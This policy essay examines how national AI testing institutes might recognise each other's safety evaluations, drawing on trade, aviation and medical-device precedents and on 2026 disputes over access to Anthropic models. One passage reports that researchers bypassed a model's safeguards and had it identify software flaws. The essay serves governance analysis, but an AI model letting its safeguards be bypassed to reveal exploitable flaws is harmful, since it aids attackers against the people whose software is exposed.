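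Acceptance can be conditional on spot checks. Suppose Britain tests 20 models and gets three of the results badly wrong. If Japan picks four of the 20 at random and repeats those tests, it saves 80% of the work but has only about a 51% chance of picking at least one of the three. With eight repeats, the chance is about 81%.

Finally, the parties need a way to stop relying on a bad result or a bad testing body. Under the 1998 agreement, a regulator that finds a product unsafe can ban or recall it immediately, but must inform the other side within 15 days. A government that doubts a testing body must give its reasons. Joint committees then have about 20 days to settle the matter, and if they can't, the doubting government can have the body suspended.

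These terms would need some changes for AI. After a testing body is suspended, the 1998 agreement generally requires countries to keep accepting its earlier results, although a regulator can refuse them on safety grounds. If a testing body's elicitation was too weak, its earlier results are probably wrong too, so an AI agreement should require the partners to review them. The 1998 agreement also requires 60 days' notice of most rule changes, which is far longer than outside evaluators usually get with a model before its release. Recalling an open-weight model also does little good once people have downloaded it.

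### Which parts of the 1998 agreement worked

The sectors had very different results, most of which Correia de Brito and colleagues trace in a case study.

| Sector | Result |
|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | In operation since December 2000 |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with each other) | In operation since December 2000 |
| Recreational boats | In operation from June 2000 to 2006, when new EU rules on emissions and noise went beyond the annex |
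| Electrical safety | Never in operation |
| Medical devices | Never in operation; defunct by 2003 after a two-year extension of the trial |
| Medicine manufacturing | Not fully implemented until 2019, under a new annex |

By 2003, the working annexes covered only about a fifth of the trade that the negotiators had hoped to include.

The electrical safety annex failed because the American workplace safety agency, OSHA, didn't trust the European process. Fifteen EU countries sent in applications for their testing bodies, largely in languages other than English, and OSHA rejected some of them over language and missing information. It also insisted on visiting European laboratories itself, although the annex said it would rely on European authorities for this. The European Commission thought OSHA was violating the agreement. Some American manufacturers liked the old system because it protected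 them from foreign competitors.

Trade negotiators had made promises that an independent regulator then had to keep. The same could happen in AI if, before the testers had compared their methods, presidents or trade ministers announced that their countries would accept each other's tests. Correia de Brito and colleagues conclude that regulators may need a long period of lighter cooperation before such an agreement works.

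The EU and US eventually adopted mutual recognition for medicines, through an annex that covers factory inspections but not drug approvals. According to EMA, the EU's medicines agency, a 2017 amendment built on years of pilot projects between the two sides. The amendment required the EU to finish assessing the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by 1 July 2017 and the FDA to assess at least eight EU countries by 1 November, according to JD Supra's *EU-U.S. Agreement for Mutual Recognition*. The agreement could end if the FDA hadn't assessed every EU country by 15 July 2019, though RAPS's *Germany joins EU-US GMP mutual recognition pact* adds that an extension was possible.

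The FDA recognised the first eight countries in 2017. EMA's *EU-US mutual recognition of inspections of medicines manufacturers enters operational phase* notes that the FDA had never before recognised another country's inspectors. It recognised the last country, Slovakia, on 11 July 2019, four days before the deadline. Assessing all 28 countries had taken five years, according to Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised*.

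The US and the EU now rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories in their own territories, according to FAMHP's *EU and US reach milestone in mutual recognition of medicines manufacturers inspections*. The EU also no longer requires companies to retest batches of medicine made and tested in the United States. But a qualified person still has to certify each batch before release, according to Fimea's *The EU and the USA reach a milestone on the mutual recognition* (2019). The two sides left vaccines, products made from blood plasma and veterinary medicines for later, according to Wired-Gov's *EU-U.S. trade talks*.

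This is encouraging for AI testers, because it shows that a cautious regulator can learn to rely on foreign colleagues. But it took 21 years from the first signature, and factory inspection was already well established when the two sides started.

### What recognition saves and costs

The evidence of economic benefit is weaker than the number of agreements might suggest. Correia de Brito and colleagues found that recognition tends to increase trade, but governments rarely report how companies use the agreements. They also estimate that repeated testing and certification probably adds no more than a few percentage points to the cost of trade between the US and the EU. Most of the cost of selling abroad comes from differences between rules, which remain when countries accept each other's tests but keep their own rules.

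Differing rules and related barriers added about 19% to the cost of American telecommunications equipment exported to the EU and 23% to the cost of European equipment exported to the US, even though the agreement for that sector was working. They added only 6.5% in each direction for electrical and electronic goods, where the electrical safety annex had failed. These estimates leave out the cost of delays, which companies care about a great deal.

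Negotiating and maintaining the agreements also takes governments a lot of staff time. If negotiating an agreement took each country 120 weeks of work, and each test it could then skip would have taken six, the country would need to skip 20 tests to recover that time, ignoring maintenance. The British institute took more than a year to evaluate its first 16 models. At that rate, the test covered by the agreement might well be out of date before the agreement saved any time overall.

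Formal recognition would let AI testers divide up the little time they get with unreleased models, which is a better reason for it than trade. The OECD study can't show how valuable this would be because, by its own account, existing agreements have little to do with managing global risks.

They did find that regulators learn from each other during the process, even when the agreement fails. After the medical devices annex collapsed, the American and European regulators continued to exchange information. Two AI institutes might gain something from a failed negotiation, though they could get much of the same benefit with less effort by running tests in parallel.

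### Agreements among many countries

Bilateral agreements become impractical in a large group. If each of the Network's ten members had to assess the other nine, they would need 90 assessments. Governments have avoided this in other fields by agreeing on a common set of rules.

Since 1981, OECD members have had to accept each other's test data when they assess chemicals, provided the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and principles of good laboratory practice. National authorities inspect the laboratories. Countries outside the OECD can also join the system, as India, Brazil and South Africa have.

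The system covers only the data, so two governments can accept the same study on rats and still disagree about whether to ban the chemical, much as Japan and Britain could draw different conclusions from a score of 40. The OECD estimated in 2019 that its chemicals programme, with this system at its centre, saves governments and companies about €309 million a year. The OECD was assessing its own programme, but the source of the savings is plausible, because safety studies are expensive and companies would otherwise have to repeat many of them.

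IT security is a closer comparison, because its testers also look for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. The Common Criteria are an international standard for testing products such as firewalls and smart cards. The standard has seven assurance levels, and the higher ones require more thorough testing. In 1998, Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed to recognise each other's certificates up to level 4, and many other countries joined later.

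In 2014 the members narrowed this arrangement. They now recognise most certificates only up to level 2, but will recognise them up to level 4 if the laboratory followed a detailed specification that an international group wrote for that type of product. The members wanted comparable results that other laboratories could reproduce, and a general standard had left too much to each laboratory's judgement. A smaller group of European countries continued to recognise some higher-level certificates among themselves.

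AI testers have agreed on even less than the Common Criteria's members had in 1998. The Network's guidance covers general good practice but contains no agreed specification for any dangerous-capability test. The history of the Common Criteria suggests testers should write such a specification before they promise to accept each other's results.

The European Commission drew a similar conclusion from the 1998 agreement. In 2004 its staff advised against new agreements with countries whose rules differed from the EU's, and recommended aligning the rules first. That year the EU and the United States agreed fairly easily to recognise each other's approvals of marine equipment, because both already followed the rules of the International Maritime Organisation.

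### An agreement between rivals

The United States and China have a recognition agreement for aircraft. Their Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness took effect in October 2017 and cover the design, production and airworthiness of civil aircraft and parts. When one country's aviation authority has approved a product, the other country's authority can build on that approval instead of starting again, but it can still examine the product before issuing its own certificate.

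The agreement has not made American approval of Chinese airliners routine. The ARJ21 regional jet never got an American certificate, and the South China Morning Post has described China's larger C919 as years away from flying in the United States.

The agreement is therefore good evidence that the two governments can agree on a procedure for recognition, but weak evidence that they will trust each other's judgement on an important product. Both governments also had strong commercial reasons to sign, because American manufacturers wanted to sell aircraft in China and Comac wanted to sell its own abroad.

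### What exists for AI

Under the EU's AI Act, organisations called "notified bodies" check certain high-risk AI systems before companies can sell them. Article 39, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Conformity Assessment Bodies of Third Countries*, says a body from outside the EU may do this work if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets the Act's requirements or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. The European Commission's *Recital 127* encourages the Commission to pursue such agreements.

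Article 39 of the EU AI Act does not cover frontier models as such. Notified bodies fall under the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, whereas general-purpose models have a separate chapter and the AI Office supervises their developers. A foreign body authorised under Article 39 could at most assess a high-risk product that contains a frontier model. The EU also does not appear to have concluded any agreement yet that would allow such authorisation for AI.

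In August 2025 the EU and the United States committed to negotiating a mutual recognition agreement on cybersecurity, according to DIGITALEUROPE's *A practical path to EU-US cybersecurity mutual recognition* (2026). This is the closest recent commitment between the two. DIGITALEUROPE is an industry association whose members would save money if they had to test their products only once. It proposes starting with a few clearly defined product categories and building on the 1998 agreement.

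The joint statement containing the commitment is not legally binding (Brussels Signal, 2025). In May 2026, nine months after the statement, DIGITALEUROPE (2026) was still calling for work on the agreement to start. Any agreement would cover the security of digital products, not whether an AI model can help someone attack them.

Britain and the EU are closer partners. They are considering a digital partnership that would increase cooperation on cybersecurity and AI, according to *UK-EU 'digital partnership' proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders* (Shepherd, 2026). The details are not settled, and the two sides could cooperate on AI without accepting each other's tests.

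### Whether there is anything to recognise yet

One objection to formal recognition is that it is premature, because testers have not settled on their methods. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, writes that methods are advancing faster than the formal standards that would make results comparable. A regulator in Ottawa or Singapore therefore cannot easily reuse a report a company prepared for the EU's AI Office.

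Much of the testing is also voluntary. In the precedents, a foreign result replaced a test that the law required. British and American testers mostly work under agreements with companies, so a foreign result wouldn't exempt anyone from a legal duty. The EU has binding rules for the developers of the most capable models, and its AI Office gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. But the office has no counterpart in Britain or the United States with similar rules.

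The usual reply is that recognition can start with one narrow test, and the precedents mostly support this. The EU and the United States succeeded in recognizing each other's factory inspections for human medicines after their broader agreement had largely failed, and the Common Criteria's members kept deeper recognition only for tests they had specified together. Recognition can also be useful without a legal duty. For example, the British institute could formally decide to rely on a Japanese result and spend its few days with a new model on something else.

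Christoph proposes an even smaller step. Regulators and institutes would agree on what every test report must contain, including the model version, the testers' access, the elicitation methods, the statistics and the known limitations. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then read a foreign report and decide whether it was good enough for its own purposes, without having agreed in advance to accept the result. This seems achievable, since the Network already recommends recording much of this information. As of February 2026, however, its members hadn't agreed on how flexible report templates should be.

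The harder problem is finding a narrow test worth recognising. Correia de Brito and colleagues observe that recognition is easiest in lightly regulated markets, where countries need it least. Similarly, three AI institutes could bring their scores on school maths close together, but no government needs a foreign certificate for that. A foreign result on hacking or biological weapons would be much more useful, but also much more dangerous if it were wrong.

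A government could recognise only foreign findings that a model is dangerous. If a foreign institute reported that a model can carry out a serious attack and supplied the logs, the government could treat the model as dangerous until its own testers showed otherwise. A false alarm would mainly cause a delay, whereas wrongly accepting a finding of safety could let a dangerous model through. With invented numbers, if accepting a correct finding has a benefit of 1, a loss of 0.25 from a false alarm gives a trust threshold of 0.20, while a loss of 4 from a mistaken finding of safety gives a threshold of 0.80. Unsettled methods also matter less for findings of danger, because a genuine successful attack is good evidence whatever method produced it.

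Rivals could abuse even this, since a government could exaggerate the dangers of a competitor's models to keep them off the market. The United States and China could instead promise to investigate each other's warnings within a fixed number of days, without promising to act on them.

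## Withdrawing from a level, and skipping one

The United States or China could abandon a promise to investigate the other's warnings without losing much, because each would still have its own testers. Withdrawing is harder for a state that has handed over secrets or stopped running its own tests. How reversible a level is depends on whether a state can stop the activity, recover what it disclosed, and manage without the partner afterwards.

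| Level | Can it stop? | Can it recover what it disclosed? | Can it manage without the partner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Yes, at any time | No, because readers keep their copies | Yes |
| Observer exchanges | Yes, by cancelling the next visit | No, because visitors remember what they saw | Yes |
| Parallel tests | Yes, between tests | Only in part, because the partner keeps the logs and any elicitation methods in them | Yes, if it ran every test itself and doesn't need the partner for access to models |
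| Shared reference datasets | Yes, but the partner keeps its copy | Only in part, because it can replace the items but can't recall dangerous ones | Mostly, if it can write its own items |
| Recognition of equivalence | Yes in law, often after a notice period | Mostly irrelevant, because it may have disclosed little | Perhaps not, if its own testers have left |

The effects of withdrawing differ most between the levels at the two ends of the table. A testing body can take a published method offline, but foreign institutes that downloaded it can keep using it. A government that revokes its recognition of foreign testing may have no secrets to recover, but it may no longer have anyone who can run the tests.

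The trust model already includes recovery, as the share *r* of a loss that a state can get back. It leaves out dependence, which can harm a state even if its partner was honest throughout. Suppose Britain relies on Japan for biological tests and stops replacing people who leave the 12-person team that used to run its own. If a quarter of the remaining staff leave each year, only about five are left after three years. Britain could revoke its recognition of Japan's tests in a day, but would need far longer to hire and train seven specialists.

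### China grounds the 737 MAX

On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed in Ethiopia and killed all 157 people on board. Another had crashed less than five months earlier. The American regulator, the FAA, had certified the model, and other countries' regulators had relied on its work.

China's regulator, CAAC, grounded the plane the next day. CGTN's *China to suspend commercial flights of Boeing 737 Max 8 jets* (2019) quotes CAAC's reason, which was that the crashes "share certain similarities", including that both planes were newly delivered. CGTN counts about 60 planes in Chinese service, but Fortune's *Boeing Under Pressure as China Grounds the 737 MAX 8* (2019) gives 96. Fortune also reports that Indonesia grounded the type.

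On the same day, the American regulator, the FAA, told its foreign counterparts in a *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019) that it had sent staff to support the investigation. It issued an emergency order only after investigators found new evidence of similarities on 13 March, as it explained a week later. By the time of that order, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had also grounded the plane.

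China was in a trade dispute with the United States at the time, so safety may not have been its only motive. But Europe's decision a day later suggests the safety concern was reasonable.

CAAC could act this fast because it didn't need to know why the planes had crashed. It also didn't have to end its 2017 aviation agreement with the United States to stop relying on the FAA's judgement. But to let the planes fly again, it needed information from the people who had designed and certified them. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that CAAC would consult the FAA and Boeing about effective safety measures before flights resumed, according to Yicai Global's *China Has No Timetable to Resume Boeing 737-8 Operations*.

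Europe's review of the Boeing 737 MAX gives a better idea of how much work independent testing takes. Patrick Ky, the head of EASA, told the European Parliament that his agency had become less and less involved in FAA-approved projects under an EU-US agreement in place since 2011. AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) reports that he now wanted a more independent role in judging American aircraft. For the MAX, EASA ran its own flight tests and simulator sessions. About 20 of its experts worked on the plane for about 20 months, according to EASA (2020). If they all worked on it full time, that was roughly 33 person-years for one aircraft type.

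EASA could do this because it still employed enough experts. A smaller regulator may only be able to choose which other regulator to follow. Macao's regulator, the AACM, suspended applications for MAX flights, citing the crashes and the precautions taken by authorities elsewhere. No MAX was registered in Macao or flying to its airport, so the suspension caused little disruption.

An AI testing body might have less evidence to act on than CAAC did. The two crashes were public, but if a foreign institute wrongly passed a model as safe, the first signs of trouble might be in incident reports that only the developer or its government had seen.

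### Switzerland loses recognition for medical devices

Sometimes the partner withdraws. Switzerland and the EU have had a mutual recognition agreement since 2002, with a chapter on medical devices. When new EU rules for these devices began to apply on 26 May 2021, the EU declined to update the chapter to match. It had made the update conditional on a broader treaty on its relations with Switzerland, and the Swiss government broke off negotiations on that treaty the same day. Recognition for medical devices lapsed, but the rest of the agreement stayed in force.

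Swiss manufacturers now had to appoint a representative inside the EU and relabel their products to sell there. The EU stopped accepting device certificates from Switzerland's certification body. The Swiss regulator also lost its place in the EU's joint monitoring of devices on the market.

Switzerland still accepted EU certificates after the break because its hospitals needed the devices. It therefore relied on European assessors, while the EU no longer relied on Swiss ones. Both sides had the same legal right to leave, but the EU had a much larger market and could manage far more easily on its own.

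A similar lapse is more likely in AI, where tests may change every few months. If two countries recognise each other's results on one version of a hacking test, either can end the recognition by refusing to approve the next version. A country could do this over an unrelated trade dispute, as the EU used medical devices to press for a broader treaty.

### Washington cuts off two models, then one institute

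On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter cited national security authorities but didn't give details of the concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Four days after the order, a member of the House of Lords said in a debate that Anthropic had had less than 90 minutes to comply (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

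Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software flaws. Anthropic says less capable models could find the same flaws, a claim that clearly serves its interests, but it still trained a new filter. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 returned at first only for a set of American organisations.

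The order stopped access within hours but couldn't undo what foreigners had already learned. The British institute had tested both models before their release and kept its findings. It presumably couldn't test them again during the suspension, because the order covered all foreign nationals. Anthropic's account of the new filter mentions tests by the American testing body but none by the British one.

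The reversal restored the earlier arrangement, and Anthropic also promised the US government expanded early access to important new models, staff to work alongside government evaluators, and computing power for their tests. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce". American testers ended up with more than they had before, but foreign testers had learned that they could lose access overnight.

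A further restriction in September was aimed at testing itself. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the British institute, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems first, and a British official confirmed the request, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

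The US has since reversed the request, according to an October report in the Telegraph. *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, Reuters' summary in the Business Times, adds that neither the companies nor President Trump's spokespeople immediately commented. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) attributes the reversal to lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Both accounts rely on the Telegraph, so the reversal is less certain than the request.

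Britain had no treaty right to the models, so the United States could withdraw access without notice. Britain's options for avoiding a repeat are limited. Asked in July how to reduce dependence on the United States, Narayan proposed securing enough of the inputs Britain can't make, finding more than one supplier, and building a few chosen things at home (Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026)). He was talking about AI generally, and mostly about chips. Finding more than one supplier doesn't work well for testing. A country can buy chips from another company, but only Anthropic can supply Mythos 5.1 for safety testing.

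In the June debate, a member of the House of Lords proposed a British-built model. It could give British companies something to use during a cutoff, but testing it would reveal little about the American models that Britain is worried about.

### Designing a cheaper exit

An expiry date lets a government withdraw without accusing anyone. If recognition of a test ends after two years unless both sides renew it, a government with doubts can let it lapse. But a partner can also use renewal as leverage, as the Swiss case shows. Giving each test a different expiry date would help, because a dispute in any one month would then put recognition of only one test at risk.

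Starting small limits how much a state can't recover if cooperation ends. If two partners share a 600-item dataset in batches of 60 and stop cooperating after the third, 420 items are still secret. Under recognition, where the main danger is dependence, a state could start by relying on its partner for two of its ten regular tests.

A state can also keep a small team of its own for the tests it hands over. Let *k* be the yearly cost of the team, *h* the chance that the partnership ends in a given year, and *L* the harm from being without testers while the state rebuilds. The team is worth keeping if

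*k* < *hL*

In an invented example that assumes the team prevents all the harm, keeping the team costs 1 and a break would cause a harm of 12. If the chance of a break is 10%, the state spends 1 to avoid an expected loss of 1.2. If the chance is 5%, the expected loss is only 0.6, and the state would do better to take the risk. Spot checks, which a recognition agreement should include anyway, would give the team the real work it needs to stay competent.

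A notice period gives the other side time to prepare when one side withdraws. The 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States lets either side end the whole agreement, or a single annex, with six months' written notice. If a testing body would need 18 months to rebuild a team, six months' notice leaves it without one for a year. Retaining a team of four or five people could shorten that gap considerably.

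A long notice period is dangerous if it applies to everything, because a partner that has decided to leave could spend the six months collecting test items and logs. Each partner should therefore be free to stop sharing material immediately, and should have to give notice only before it stops running tests that the other side depends on.

### Whether easy exit weakens the promise

Easy withdrawal also has a drawback, since a partner can't rely much on a promise that the other side can drop at any time. Britain would be unwise to give up its biological testers if Japan might leave next month, so the two countries would save little work.

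Easy exit can also make cheating more attractive, because it lowers the value of the future cooperation that a cheat would lose. Suppose each further year of cooperation is worth *v* to the partner, and the chance that cooperation survives from one year to the next is *s*. The future cooperation is then worth

*V* = *vs* / (1 − *s*)

In the earlier example, a partner that could gain 2 by cheating, with a 75% chance of being caught, stayed honest if *V* was above about 2.7. With *v* = 0.6 and a 90% chance of survival each year, *V* is 5.4, so the partner stays honest. If easier exit lowers the yearly chance of survival to 80%, *V* falls to 2.4 and the partner does better by cheating.

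Making it hard to leave doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because a state that would lose too much by leaving has to put up with a partner that becomes careless or demands more. Governments that foresee this may refuse to join, which leaves no commitment at all. Refusal to join is probably the bigger problem for rivals, because neither is likely to sign an agreement it can't leave.

One compromise is to make suspension easy for safety reasons and slow for any other reason. China's grounding of the MAX would count as a safety suspension, because CAAC stated its reasons and its conditions for resuming flights. But a government can claim a safety or security reason for almost anything, and the June letter to Anthropic cited national security without details. An agreement could require a government to give evidence within, say, 15 days or lift the suspension. Governments would probably insist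 on an exception for classified evidence, which would weaken the rule for the most sensitive tests.

### Whether the levels have an order

Every level except publication requires a written method, but the partners can exchange it privately. For example, British and American testers can compare how they test AI models for biological weapons risks without first publishing their methods.

Observer visits are the easiest level to skip. The Network's members ran three joint testing exercises without any known observer exchange, and two institutes with the same open-weight model don't need to visit each other. Rivals may even do better to start with parallel tests, since a visit can expose more than a test on public items. A visit is more useful when the model is closed, because someone may need to check on site which model the host is running.

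Partners need to run parallel tests before sharing datasets only if they will use the datasets to compare institutes rather than models. In that case, they should practise on public questions first, because if a gap like Singapore's on school maths first appeared on a secret dataset, a distrustful partner might take it for manipulation.

Recognition doesn't legally require any of the other levels. Japan designates foreign testing bodies without an agreement, and Switzerland accepts European certificates on its own. To do this wisely, a government needs to know the foreign testers' method and have some evidence that they apply it properly, which can come from visits, parallel tests or spot checks. Agreements without that basis can fail, as the electrical safety annex did, or shrink, as the Common Criteria arrangement did in 2014.

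A government needs less preparation if it recognises only a foreign institute's findings of danger, because it can check the logs of a successful attack without having visited the institute or shared a dataset with it.

States don't have to leave the levels in order either. A government that revokes recognition can go straight back to parallel tests if it still has people who can run them.
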